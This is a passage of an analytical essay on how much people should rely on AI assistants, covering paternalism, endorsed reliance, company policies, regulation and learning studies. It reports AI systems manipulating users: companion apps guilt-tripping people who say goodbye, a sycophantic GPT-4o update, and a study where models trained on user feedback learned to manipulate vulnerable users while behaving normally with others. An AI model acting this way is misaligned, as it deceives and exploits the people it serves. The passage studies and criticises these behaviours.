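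In *Analysis Terminable and Interminable* (1937), Sigmund Freud asked whether an analysis ever reaches a natural end. He had once set a deadline for finishing the treatment of a patient now known as the Wolf Man and thought him cured, but the man later needed treatment again. Freud doubted that analysis could protect people against inner conflicts that weren't yet troubling them, and he advised analysts to return to analysis themselves every five years or so. He still regarded ending a particular treatment as a practical matter. His essay therefore supports letting people return to treatment, as Beck's patients do for booster sessions, more than it supports continuous treatment. Kelly and colleagues similarly prefer to keep some access to AI mental health tools open.

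A lasting condition also doesn't make every need permanent. A woman with recurring depression may always need someone to turn to, but she may also learn to recognize the first signs of an episode and then need less help with that. Designers can also easily misjudge who will recover. If a designer assumes that a lonely nineteen-year-old will always need a confidant, the assistant may help make that need permanent.

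### The charge of paternalism

Philosophers speak of paternalism when someone interferes with a person's choices, without their consent, for that person's own good. An assistant that gradually reduces its help without being asked to can be accused of this. When the translator asks what an idiom means, the assistant asks what she thinks it means, even though she is an adult with a deadline and didn't agree to a lesson.

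The objection to giving less direct help is more serious when the user is disabled, because the assistant often can't tell which kind of help a user needs. A dyslexic accountant and a ten-year-old may ask it to correct the same misspelled sentence. If the assistant starts replying with spelling hints, the accountant has to disclose a disability to get back the help he had the day before, and he may have to do so again in the next conversation.

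A designer who favours fading can reply that every assistant has some default behaviour, and that a default of complete, instant answers also shapes users, who didn't choose it either. Users may not notice its effect on them, because an ability can weaken unnoticed while the tool works, as the wheelchair user's did. When people lack information that would change their decision, leaving them alone isn't obviously more respectful than telling them.

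That reply justifies telling people about the risk and offering them another way of working. It also justifies giving hints by default in a product for schools, where students have come to learn and teachers have set the goals. It doesn't justify secretly giving worse answers to adults who want the work done, because a designer who worries that these adults are badly informed can inform them. The designer of a general-purpose assistant can ask users for the kind of agreement a CBT patient gives, but has to accept that many will say no.

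## The view that users should decide how much they rely

On a third view, adults should decide for themselves whether to work with less help, which some will agree to and many won't. An assistant should support *endorsed reliance*, meaning reliance that the person would approve of after informed reflection, rather than try to make itself unnecessary or make people need it. If the translator has thought about what she might lose by no longer writing her own invoices and still wants the assistant to draft them, it should do so.

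### What counts as endorsement

This standard differs from giving people whatever they ask for. A person's *revealed preferences* are the ones their choices show. The shopkeeper opens his assistant every night, which reveals a preference for doing so, but if a friend asked him on a Sunday afternoon, he might say he would rather have slept. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) contrast revealed preferences with those a person would have if they were fully informed and had time to think clearly. They write that developers tend to use revealed preferences because clicks and ratings are easier to optimize for, but that such data are only "a remote proxy" for what people care about more deeply.

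Users sometimes do reflect on how much to rely on an assistant, as did the graduate student in the study by Oh and colleagues who decided against learning to code alone. But people are usually in the middle of a task when they use an assistant, so it has to estimate what they would say if they stopped to think.

The reflection also has to be informed. A person needs to know which skills may fade, what happens if the service closes, and what other help exists. So the visually impaired user who has never heard of the support programme hasn't endorsed going without it.

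People can depend on an assistant and still endorse relying on it. A blind man who has an assistant read him his letters would probably still endorse the arrangement even though his letters go unread during an outage. Even light use can be reliance that the user doesn't endorse. A father who asks an assistant once a year to write his daughter's birthday letter may wish he had written it himself.

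### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses almost exactly this standard. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection" in its constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude should simply write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest. When people turn to Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to give that support and encourage them to have other sources too. The company wants people to return to Claude as they would to a good friend, because they gain something from it and not because they feel compelled to.

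OpenAI sets out its rules in a document called the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of 29 October 2026, presents a version organized around five values. One is human agency, and facilitating it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That value alone could justify turning every request into a lesson, but OpenAI calls another, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach and describes it as helping people pursue what matters to them.

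*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on how the model should handle the gap between what people ask for and what they might want on reflection. According to OpenAI, a model that optimizes for immediate approval fails people in situations they didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. OpenAI therefore wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

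That last rule is an important safeguard for any standard based on hypothetical approval. Without it, an assistant could repeatedly overrule people by claiming that they would approve on reflection. Mowshowitz thinks the new version is less helpful in hard cases, because many of its examples have obvious answers. Few people would object to a warning about an angry email. It is harder to say what a model should do for someone who has asked for comfort every night for a month and says it helps.

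OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance are more specific. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* says the model should support people's ties to the wider world and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside the company, describes the goal as a default personality that is warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user". The essay says ChatGPT should have no invented backstory, romantic interests or fear of death, because these would invite unhealthy dependence.

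In the same month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65 to 80%, and the company introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* adds that OpenAI trained the new system to discourage exclusive attachment, and that clinicians helped define when attachment is unhealthy. The 65 to 80% reduction covers sensitive conversations in general and is based on OpenAI's own standard for a good reply, so it doesn't measure whether any user became less dependent.

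In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to optimizing for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that does people no good. OpenAI's *updating model spec with teen protections* mentions reminders to take a break during long sessions and a council of outside experts on well-being. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made fading (gradually withdrawing help) a general rule. Their assistants are supposed to help people learn when those people want to.

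### Someone who wants to learn and asks for finished code

In March, a museum curator tells her AI assistant that she wants to learn Python so she can stop pestering the IT department. At half past four on a Friday in April, she asks it for a finished script that merges two catalogues. The assistant still has her March remark in its memory.

If the assistant just writes the script to merge the catalogues, it ignores the user's remark that she wanted to learn Python. After twenty Fridays of this, she may still be unable to write a script herself, and she could fairly complain that she had told the assistant what she wanted. If it instead replies with a hint about how to open a file, it treats one remark as a standing instruction. She may have a meeting at five, or she may have wanted Python for making charts and regard merging catalogues as a chore.

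The curator may have been tired in April, but her plan in March to learn Python wasn't necessarily more reflective. People also plan to learn things in moments of optimism, and she may have sensibly given up on Python since then. An assistant therefore can't identify what she would endorse by always siding with the more ambitious statement.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules lead to similar behaviour in the curator's case. Anthropic counts a user's stated wish to improve as a reason for Claude to respond differently. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the new Model Spec, OpenAI wants the model to adjust its answers to what it knows about a person, without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of the request. The curator asked for a finished script, so the assistant could write it, point out the four lines that do the merging, and offer to help her write the next one herself. If nothing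 suggested that she was in a hurry, it could first ask whether she wanted to try the merging step.

One such question takes her a few seconds to answer, but a tenth question would be irritating. She could avoid the questions by choosing in advance, for example, to get hints in the mornings and finished code after four. Some users switch off tutoring limits, and it can be hard to tell whether they have given in to temptation or changed their minds.

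The answer would be different if she were taking a programming course with an exam in June. She would need to learn to program more than she needed the script, so the assistant would have more reason to start with a hint. She could still insist on the finished code, and the view that users should decide implies that the assistant should give it to an adult who insists, perhaps while mentioning the exam.

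### Relationships that last for months

The curator can judge next week whether she is glad to have the script. Someone who has confided in an assistant for a year is in a worse position to judge, because their attachment may affect the judgment. For relationships of this kind, Manzini and colleagues propose four values from the ethics of human relationships as a minimum, and leave people to decide what sort of relationship with an AI, if any, they want beyond that.

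The value called **benefit** counts against a relationship whose burdens consistently outweigh what the person gets from it. **Flourishing** concerns whether the relationship leaves people room, over the long run, to become who they want to be. **Autonomy** means acting on one's own motives and without undue pressure. **Care** is a commitment to meet the needs of someone who depends on you, which here falls mainly on the developer.

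On flourishing, Manzini and colleagues do not ask that everyone use an assistant for self-improvement, and they point out that this would be odd to demand even of friendships. They worry that developers will build only for immediate wants, so that people who would like help to grow can't find it. They cite a user of Replika, a companion app, who liked that a robot came without family, children or friends to deal with. People who get used to such company may start to expect the same from other humans, or withdraw from them. Manzini and colleagues leave open whether assistants should follow users' inferred preferences or some idea of their longer-term interests, and whether the answer should depend on age.

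In medical ethics, consent is valid only if the person is capable of giving it, decides free of control by others, and has enough information. Emotional attachment to an assistant can be as harmless as a child's attachment to a toy, but Manzini and colleagues argue that when it makes leaving difficult or impossible, the person is less able to make free and informed decisions. If that person says they approve of their reliance, their approval is therefore weaker evidence than the translator's.

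This kind of dependence can develop without anyone intending it, because people respond to humanlike behaviour largely involuntarily. Manzini and colleagues want developers to test for it and not to cause it deliberately, as they would by having an assistant tell users that it missed them. They suggest that developers learn from therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance. They also doubt that accepting terms and conditions once is enough, because many people don't read them and nobody can foresee at the first login everything they will use a general-purpose assistant for. But asking repeatedly can wear people out, so they call for research on how to respect people's choices over time without doing that.

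*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp et al., 2025) argues that the norms for an AI system should depend on the social role it occupies, such as teacher or employee. This is difficult to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because its role can change. Manzini and colleagues imagine a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and starts to confide in it. A tutor should withhold some answers, but it would be cruel to respond that way when the student is confiding in it.

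Developers' care matters because users can't guarantee the conditions under which they rely on an assistant. Manzini and colleagues think developers who let people depend on them for essential needs take on a duty to at least reduce the harm if they end the service. They give the example of Luka, the company behind Replika, which removed some features in early 2023, leaving some users feeling that they had lost a best friend. A person might reasonably endorse relying on an assistant if they would get a year's notice before it closed, but not if they would get no such notice.

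Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they draw on Western ethical traditions and that the comparison with human relationships is imperfect. They assume that an assistant feels no concern for its user. It also has no reason to fear the user's anger or disappointment, which help discourage human friends from behaving badly. Some people may also choose an assistant because they want something other than a human relationship.

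### When use changes what people want

Users' endorsement is an unreliable standard if using an assistant changes what they endorse. Shi and colleagues, for example, describe a month-long trial in which daily personal conversations with ChatGPT increased people's preference for discussing personal matters with AI. If a participant would have disapproved of nightly conversations in week one but approves of them in week five, it isn't obvious which judgment a designer should respect.

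Manzini and colleagues cite research suggesting that recommender systems, which choose what people see next on a website, may have an incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. An assistant could do this without anyone planning it. If it makes people content with quick reassurance, they will rate quick reassurance highly, and their ratings will seem to show that the assistant is giving them what they want.

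A defender of endorsement can reply that preferences often change for good reasons. Someone who learns to read music, for example, may start to enjoy string quartets. The philosopher John Christman proposed testing such changes by asking whether the person would have resisted them if they had paid attention to how they came about. A woman who prefers to ask an assistant about her blood tests because it explains them clearly would probably not object to how she came to prefer it, but she might well object if she learned that the company had designed it to make leaving feel awkward.

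This test makes the standard more demanding, because people would have to be able to find out how an assistant had influenced them. Companies have most of the relevant information, and they also have a financial interest in what people find.

### What companies gain from continued use

Shi and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to optimize what they can measure, such as time spent, number of messages and return visits. They think this encourages assistants that flatter people and agree with them too readily, which researchers call *sycophancy*. An assistant that remembers personal details can also increase people's attachment to it.

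The strength of the incentive depends on how a company makes money. A company that charges a flat monthly fee mainly wants users to renew, while one that sells advertising benefits directly from the extra time they spend. OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which makes its promise about time on site more important and harder to keep.

The clearest evidence of deliberate or tolerated retention tactics comes from companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined how six of the most downloaded apps replied to 1,200 farewells from users. Roughly four in ten replies used at least one of six tactics. Some companions complained that the user was leaving so soon, or hinted at something the user would miss. Others made the user feel guilty,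 pressed for an answer, carried on as if nobody had said goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. One app, designed for well-being, used none of these, so a companion app can evidently do without them.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with 3,300 US adults, in which a chatbot responded to goodbyes either neutrally or with one of the tactics. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that measures only session length could mistake tactics that drive users away for a success.

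These results are a strong argument against treating use as approval. They apply less to ChatGPT or Claude, which people mostly open to get something done. The greater concern with general-purpose assistants is how developers train them.

Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had become too flattering. The company attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On this account, users' ratings of individual answers helped make the model more flattering, though nobody had asked for that.

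Training on approval can also produce behaviour that most users never see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. Real users may respond differently, but the experiment shows how a company that checks average satisfaction or tests a sample of ordinary conversations could miss the people it is harming.

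Data from real conversations suggest that users' approval in the moment can differ from their approval later. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), which reports the company's research in *Who's in Charge?*, covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that might undermine people's own judgment about what is true, what they value or what to do. Users rated these conversations more favourably than others. But ratings fell below the usual level where there were signs that people had acted on Claude's value judgments or taken actions it had chosen for them. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave favourable ratings.

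The drop in ratings is what one would expect if people sometimes regret reliance they liked at the time. The exception is more worrying for the view that users should decide, because someone who has been misled without knowing it can reflect at length and still endorse the assistant that misled them. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature that helps people reflect on how they use Claude. It may help someone notice that they have asked for advice on every email this month, but it can't by itself show them that the advice was wrong.

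### Limits from outside

If companies profit from reliance and using an assistant affects what people approve of, a natural response is to let users decide how much they rely on it, within limits that someone else sets. Several governments have started to set such limits, mostly for companionship services.

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell people that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide, including referral to crisis services. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other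 features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part. As a result, the law interrupts long sessions for some users but doesn't address most of the causes of those sessions.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal users. The law extends the reminder that the companion isn't human to adults, who must see it at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that.

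China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, went further in draft rules of December 2025 on services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft would forbid providers from designing these services to replace social contact or induce addiction. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were, step in when they found extreme emotions or addiction, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. They would also have to let people leave easily, which would rule out the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. To assess dependence, companies would have to monitor people's most private conversations more closely.

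None of these three texts requires fading. Break reminders depend on how long someone has been talking, regardless of whether they can manage alone. A user who takes a ten-minute break every three hours could remain as dependent as before. A law requiring fading would be hard to write because it would have to specify which abilities people should regain. It would also risk taking support away from those who need it permanently.

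Shi and colleagues think California's law has the wrong scope and the wrong timescale. They want it to cover general-purpose assistants unambiguously, since that is where much emotional support happens. They also want regulators to look at how people's behaviour changes over months, where current rules look at single conversations. Among their proposals are:

- a notice when someone signs up that use may change whom they turn to for support;
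- a notice when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support;
- a separation between emotional support and the engagement measures that companies use;
- prompts to take the same concern to a friend, relative or professional;
- a limit on what assistants remember between emotionally supportive conversations;
- independent audits of whether heavy use for support goes with loneliness or less human contact.

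They cite the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to his family's testimony to the US Senate, the chatbot presented itself as knowing him better than his brother did. Reminders about the length of a session don't address a bond of that kind, which formed over many sessions.

The notices fit well with a standard of informed reflection because they give people information and leave the choice to them, although people stop reading them. The limit on memory is harder to reconcile with that standard. Memory can strengthen attachment, as Shi and colleagues fear, but without it an assistant wouldn't know that a user said in March that they wanted to rely on it less. A rule could let users keep such instructions while restricting what else the assistant stores.

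### How released models behave in tests

Published rules describe how companies want their models to behave. Several groups have tested how models actually behave, but most of these tests used versions that companies have since replaced.

HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon and colleagues released in 2025, measures six kinds of behaviour that support people's control over their lives, including encouraging learning, leaving important decisions to the user and maintaining social boundaries. The researchers used language models to write the test conversations and grade the replies, which let them run 500 tests for each kind of behaviour. They found low to moderate support overall, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at not manipulating users' values. More capable models weren't consistently better, so developers can't expect general improvements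 in capability to solve the problem.

INTIMA, a benchmark from researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, focuses on companionship. It has 368 prompts based on 31 behaviours, partly drawn from what users write about their relationships with AI. In 2025 the researchers tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, and classified replies by whether they reinforced companionship, maintained boundaries or did neither. Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common in all four models. But a warm reply isn't necessarily harmful, and a person who has just lost a parent may be worse off if a model responds by explaining its limitations.

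DarkBench, also from 2025, includes a test of whether chatbots try to keep users by presenting themselves as friends. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, did so in 97% of the test conversations. The rate varied between models, which suggests that it depends on developers' choices.

Short tests like these can catch a chatbot that claims to be someone's friend, but they are less suited to measuring endorsed reliance, which depends on what a particular person wants over months. If the curator's assistant gave her the finished script on Friday afternoon, a grader looking for encouragement to learn might mark it down, but someone would have to ask her in June to find out whether the grader was right.

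## Do people do better alone after help has been withdrawn gradually?

The view that an assistant should work toward not being needed implies that constant help weakens people's unaided performance and that gradually withdrawing the help protects it. Researchers can test both predictions, and either could be right without the other. If students who get constant answers end up worse at algebra, a designer could gradually withdraw the answers, or could replace them with hints and keep giving hints for years.

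Weaker performance can mean that someone never learned a skill or that they lost it. A student whose assistant does all her algebra may never learn algebra, while a doctor who has read scans for twenty years may get worse at it once software starts reading them first. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, uses the word deskilling only for cases like the doctor's, where someone loses a skill they had. Many trials of AI assistants have tested people who were learning something new, so a low score in those trials means that people learned less, not that they lost a skill.

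### Learning something new with an assistant

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on one of the largest trials, held at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand students took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on exercises, and then they sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

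The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had also given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the book-only students on the exercises and 17% lower on the exam (roughly 27 marks out of 100, against 32). Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher on the exercises and about the same as the book-only students on the exam.

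GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time, so its mistakes might have misled students. Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong, and found little sign of this. The most common message students sent GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues think the main cause of the poor exam results was that students relied on it instead of solving the practice problems themselves.

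This trial is good evidence that an assistant that gives answers can hinder learning. It didn't test fading, because GPT Tutor's safeguards were hints and correct solutions, not a gradual reduction in help. GPT Base had neither safeguard, so the trial can't show how much the hints alone contributed. Students with GPT Tutor learned no more than students with a textbook, even though they had done more than twice as well during practice.

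Students who used GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. So if a student approved of relying on GPT Base, that approval would not have been informed.

In the Turkish classrooms, the exam came straight after the practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a much longer period, the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, using millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform. It reports that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. The analysis relies on differences in how easily students could hand a problem to a chatbot and whether anyone was supervising them, because nobody assigned students to use AI or go without it. Something else affecting the same problems may have changed over those years, but the pattern fits the results from the Turkish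 classrooms.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among programmers. In their trial, run through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, 52 people who already knew Python had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who'd had the assistant scored about 4 points lower, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster.

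The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. Programmers without the assistant typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what was wrong, compared with one error for those who had it. This matches the junior developer's explanation of why he can't catch a bug.

Quiz scores within the assistant group varied widely with how people used the assistant. Seven people asked it only about concepts, wrote the code themselves, and averaged 65%. Four had it write everything and averaged 39%. Four others kept asking it to find and fix their errors and averaged 24%. Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They averaged 86%, so getting a finished answer doesn't always prevent learning. These groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own way of working, so those curious enough to question finished code might have done well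 anyway.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, got around part of this problem by varying the number of points charged for help. They analysed results from 124 people who solved puzzles by putting six objects in order from five clues, earning one point per solved puzzle. Everyone worked alone before and after a 20-minute middle phase. In that phase, some people could get no help, while others could give up either a tenth or nearly a fifth of a point each time they wanted to see the correct position of one object.

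All three groups got faster at placing objects correctly. Between the first phase and the last, people without help gained 1.95 correct placements a minute, those whose help was harder to get gained 1.66, and those whose help was easy to get gained 1.32. We would expect this order if easy help gets in the way of learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between easy help and no help passed only a lenient statistical test, and all three groups were equally accurate in the last phase. People who'd had easy help were still slower in that phase, taking about 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for those who'd had none.

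Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent more of the middle phase working alone before asking for help. The number of requests they made had no detectable effect. Wu and colleagues didn't control how long people waited, so perhaps patient people learn more anyway. If waiting does help, an assistant could let people ask as often as they like, as long as they try first.

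Some AI help leads to more learning than no help. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. The ChatGPT group improved by 17% and the group without help by less than 2%. Other experiments have found no clear effect. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with an assistant did better at a board game while they had it, but had no reliable advantage or disadvantage afterwards. The people who did best with the assistant tended to do worse without it.

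The prediction that constant help weakens learners' unaided performance therefore holds fairly well when the assistant supplies the answers, but the trials give little reason to expect harm from an assistant that gives hints.

### Losing a skill people already have

Liu and colleagues tested something closer to an existing skill. They recruited 1,222 adults online for three experiments, with sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. Two experiments used fractions, which most adults have learned at school, and the third used reading comprehension. Some people had an assistant beside the problems that ran on GPT-5 and already had the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip problems without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

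| Experiment | Solved alone, after having AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after having AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by asking the assistant. The AI group may therefore have included weaker people who would have been excluded from the comparison group. In the second experiment, they selected people with a pretest that everyone took without AI. The difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is the better estimate for fractions.

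People don't forget how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour, but those who lost the assistant had done less practice that day than the others. They may also have been less willing to make an effort, especially as they earned nothing extra for correct answers. Liu and colleagues didn't test anyone later, so they don't know whether the effect lasts an hour or a week, or whether it builds up in someone who uses an assistant every day. If it wears off by the next morning, it would hardly matter to the translator, who has a whole night to get used to her dictionaries again.

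Another result from the second experiment shows the risk of comparing people who used an assistant in different ways. The 37 people who had access to the assistant but reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% for people who never had access. An assistant they didn't use is unlikely to have made them better at fractions. More likely, the people who chose not to use it were unusually able or determined, although the groups' pretest scores were similar.

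The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. They switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

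In the three months before the doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the software may become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

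This study compared two periods without randomisation, and a lot changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with the software. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer growths. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest drops, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

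Trials of such software usually show that it raises detection by several percentage points, yet these doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software on, down from 28.4% before it arrived. Perhaps their own skill had dropped so far that the software only partly made up for it. But a change in patients or workload would also lower detection rates both with and without the software. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% is also small enough to be due to chance.

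The Polish figures justify a proper trial, which Budzyń and colleagues call for, but they are weak grounds for telling experienced professionals that an assistant will erode their skills within three months. If it does, the remedy may be simple. *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as easier to detect and repair than other harms to trainees, because the obvious treatment is to bring back the practice and earlier assessments show what the person could once do, a record that doesn't exist for someone who never acquired the skill.

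### What older research found about fading

In *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Motor Skill Learning* (1990), Winstein and Schmidt had people practise a precise pattern of arm movements with a lever. Some people saw how accurate they had been after every attempt. Others saw it after only half their attempts, often at first and then less and less. On a test without feedback a day later, the people whose feedback had been gradually reduced did better.

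A common explanation is that feedback guides people so well that they stop noticing how the movement feels, which leaves them without guidance when the feedback stops. But the faded group also received half as much feedback overall, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of reducing feedback gradually from the benefit of having less of it.

*From Scaffolding to Internalization* (2026) found a similar pattern in training for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Trainees practised chest compressions with visual cues and physical guidance that either stayed constant or faded as they progressed. In a test straight afterwards, the trainees with constant support pressed more accurately. Thirty days later, those whose support had faded did clearly better on both depth and rhythm. Only about two dozen people took part, and guidance in a manual skill is very different from a conversation with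 an assistant.

The reversal still matters for interpreting the AI trials, because Bastani and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Wu and colleagues all tested people within minutes of removing the assistant. If fading helps only after some weeks, a trial that compared faded with constant AI help and tested people on the same day could show better results for constant help, even if fading was better in the long run.

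For schoolwork, much of the evidence comes from worked examples, which are problems with the full solution written out. *From Example Study to Problem Solving* (Renkl, Atkinson and colleagues, 2002) gave students complete solutions at first and then left out more and more steps. These students did better on similar new problems than students who alternated between studying complete solutions and solving whole problems. The results for unfamiliar kinds of problem were less consistent.

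One reason to fade worked examples is that they stop helping as people learn. Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues (2003) reviewed this pattern in *The Expertise Reversal Effect*. Beginners learn more from studying solutions than from trying to solve problems, because they don't yet know what to try. People who have learned the method gain little from solutions and can even do worse with them, because they have to read explanations they don't need. In one set of experiments, trade apprentices learning to program electrical circuits learned more from examples at first, but more from solving problems after further training.

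This supports fading, but it also counts against withholding help from beginners. An assistant that only asks a complete novice questions may be making the opposite mistake to GPT Base. For the museum curator who wants to learn Python, a finished script with a clear explanation might be the best lesson in her first week but a poor one a few months later.

The closest test of contingent fading comes from geometry. Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, compared three versions of a computer tutor. The first gave students problems with ordinary tutoring, the second added worked examples that faded on a fixed schedule, and the third faded the examples when a student's explanations showed understanding. In both a laboratory and a classroom experiment, students learned most from the third version, so how the tutor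 faded its help mattered.

Results with human teachers are more mixed. *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom* (Van de Pol, Volman and colleagues, 2015) studied 30 teachers in the Netherlands and their 768 students, who worked in small groups on a project about the European Union. Some of the teachers had been trained in contingent support, which meant finding out what a group understood before deciding how much to help. When groups worked on their own for long stretches between the teacher's visits, support that closely fitted their understanding led to better achievement, once the researchers controlled for students' effort. When the teacher came by often, less closely fitted support worked better.

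One possible reason is that a teacher who often stops to diagnose what students understand interrupts their work. An AI assistant is always available, so it may resemble the teacher who comes by often. If so, an assistant that carefully assesses the user before every reply could do worse than one that answers plainly and then leaves the user alone for a while.

The strongest evidence against fading comes from a meta-analysis by Belland, Walker and colleagues (2017), *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education*. It pooled the results of 144 experiments on software that supports students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Students with such support did better than students without it by 0.46 standard deviations on average, a moderate effect. But the benefit did not differ significantly between software that faded its support,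 software that added support, and software that did neither. It also did not differ significantly between software that changed its support according to the student's performance and software that followed a fixed schedule.

If fading were essential, software that never faded should have done worse. But the experiments differed in many other ways, including subject, age and length, which could hide a real effect of fading. Comparing experiments gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning students to faded or constant support, as Salden and colleagues did. Much of the software in the meta-analysis also didn't adjust its support, which leaves fewer examples of fading to judge by.

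Another, simpler explanation may be that much educational software asks questions or suggests what to consider next, and leaves the answer to the student. The Turkish trial suggests that such help does little harm even when it never fades. Fading would then matter mainly for help that does the student's part of the work, such as a written-out solution or an essay written by a chatbot.

### Tutoring that carried over to the next topic

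*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, describes a classroom trial in the United Kingdom that tested whether AI tutoring could help students with problems they had not yet seen. For seven weeks, 165 students aged 13 to 15 worked through short units on Eedi. Students who got the first question of a unit wrong either received a prewritten hint or chatted with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching.

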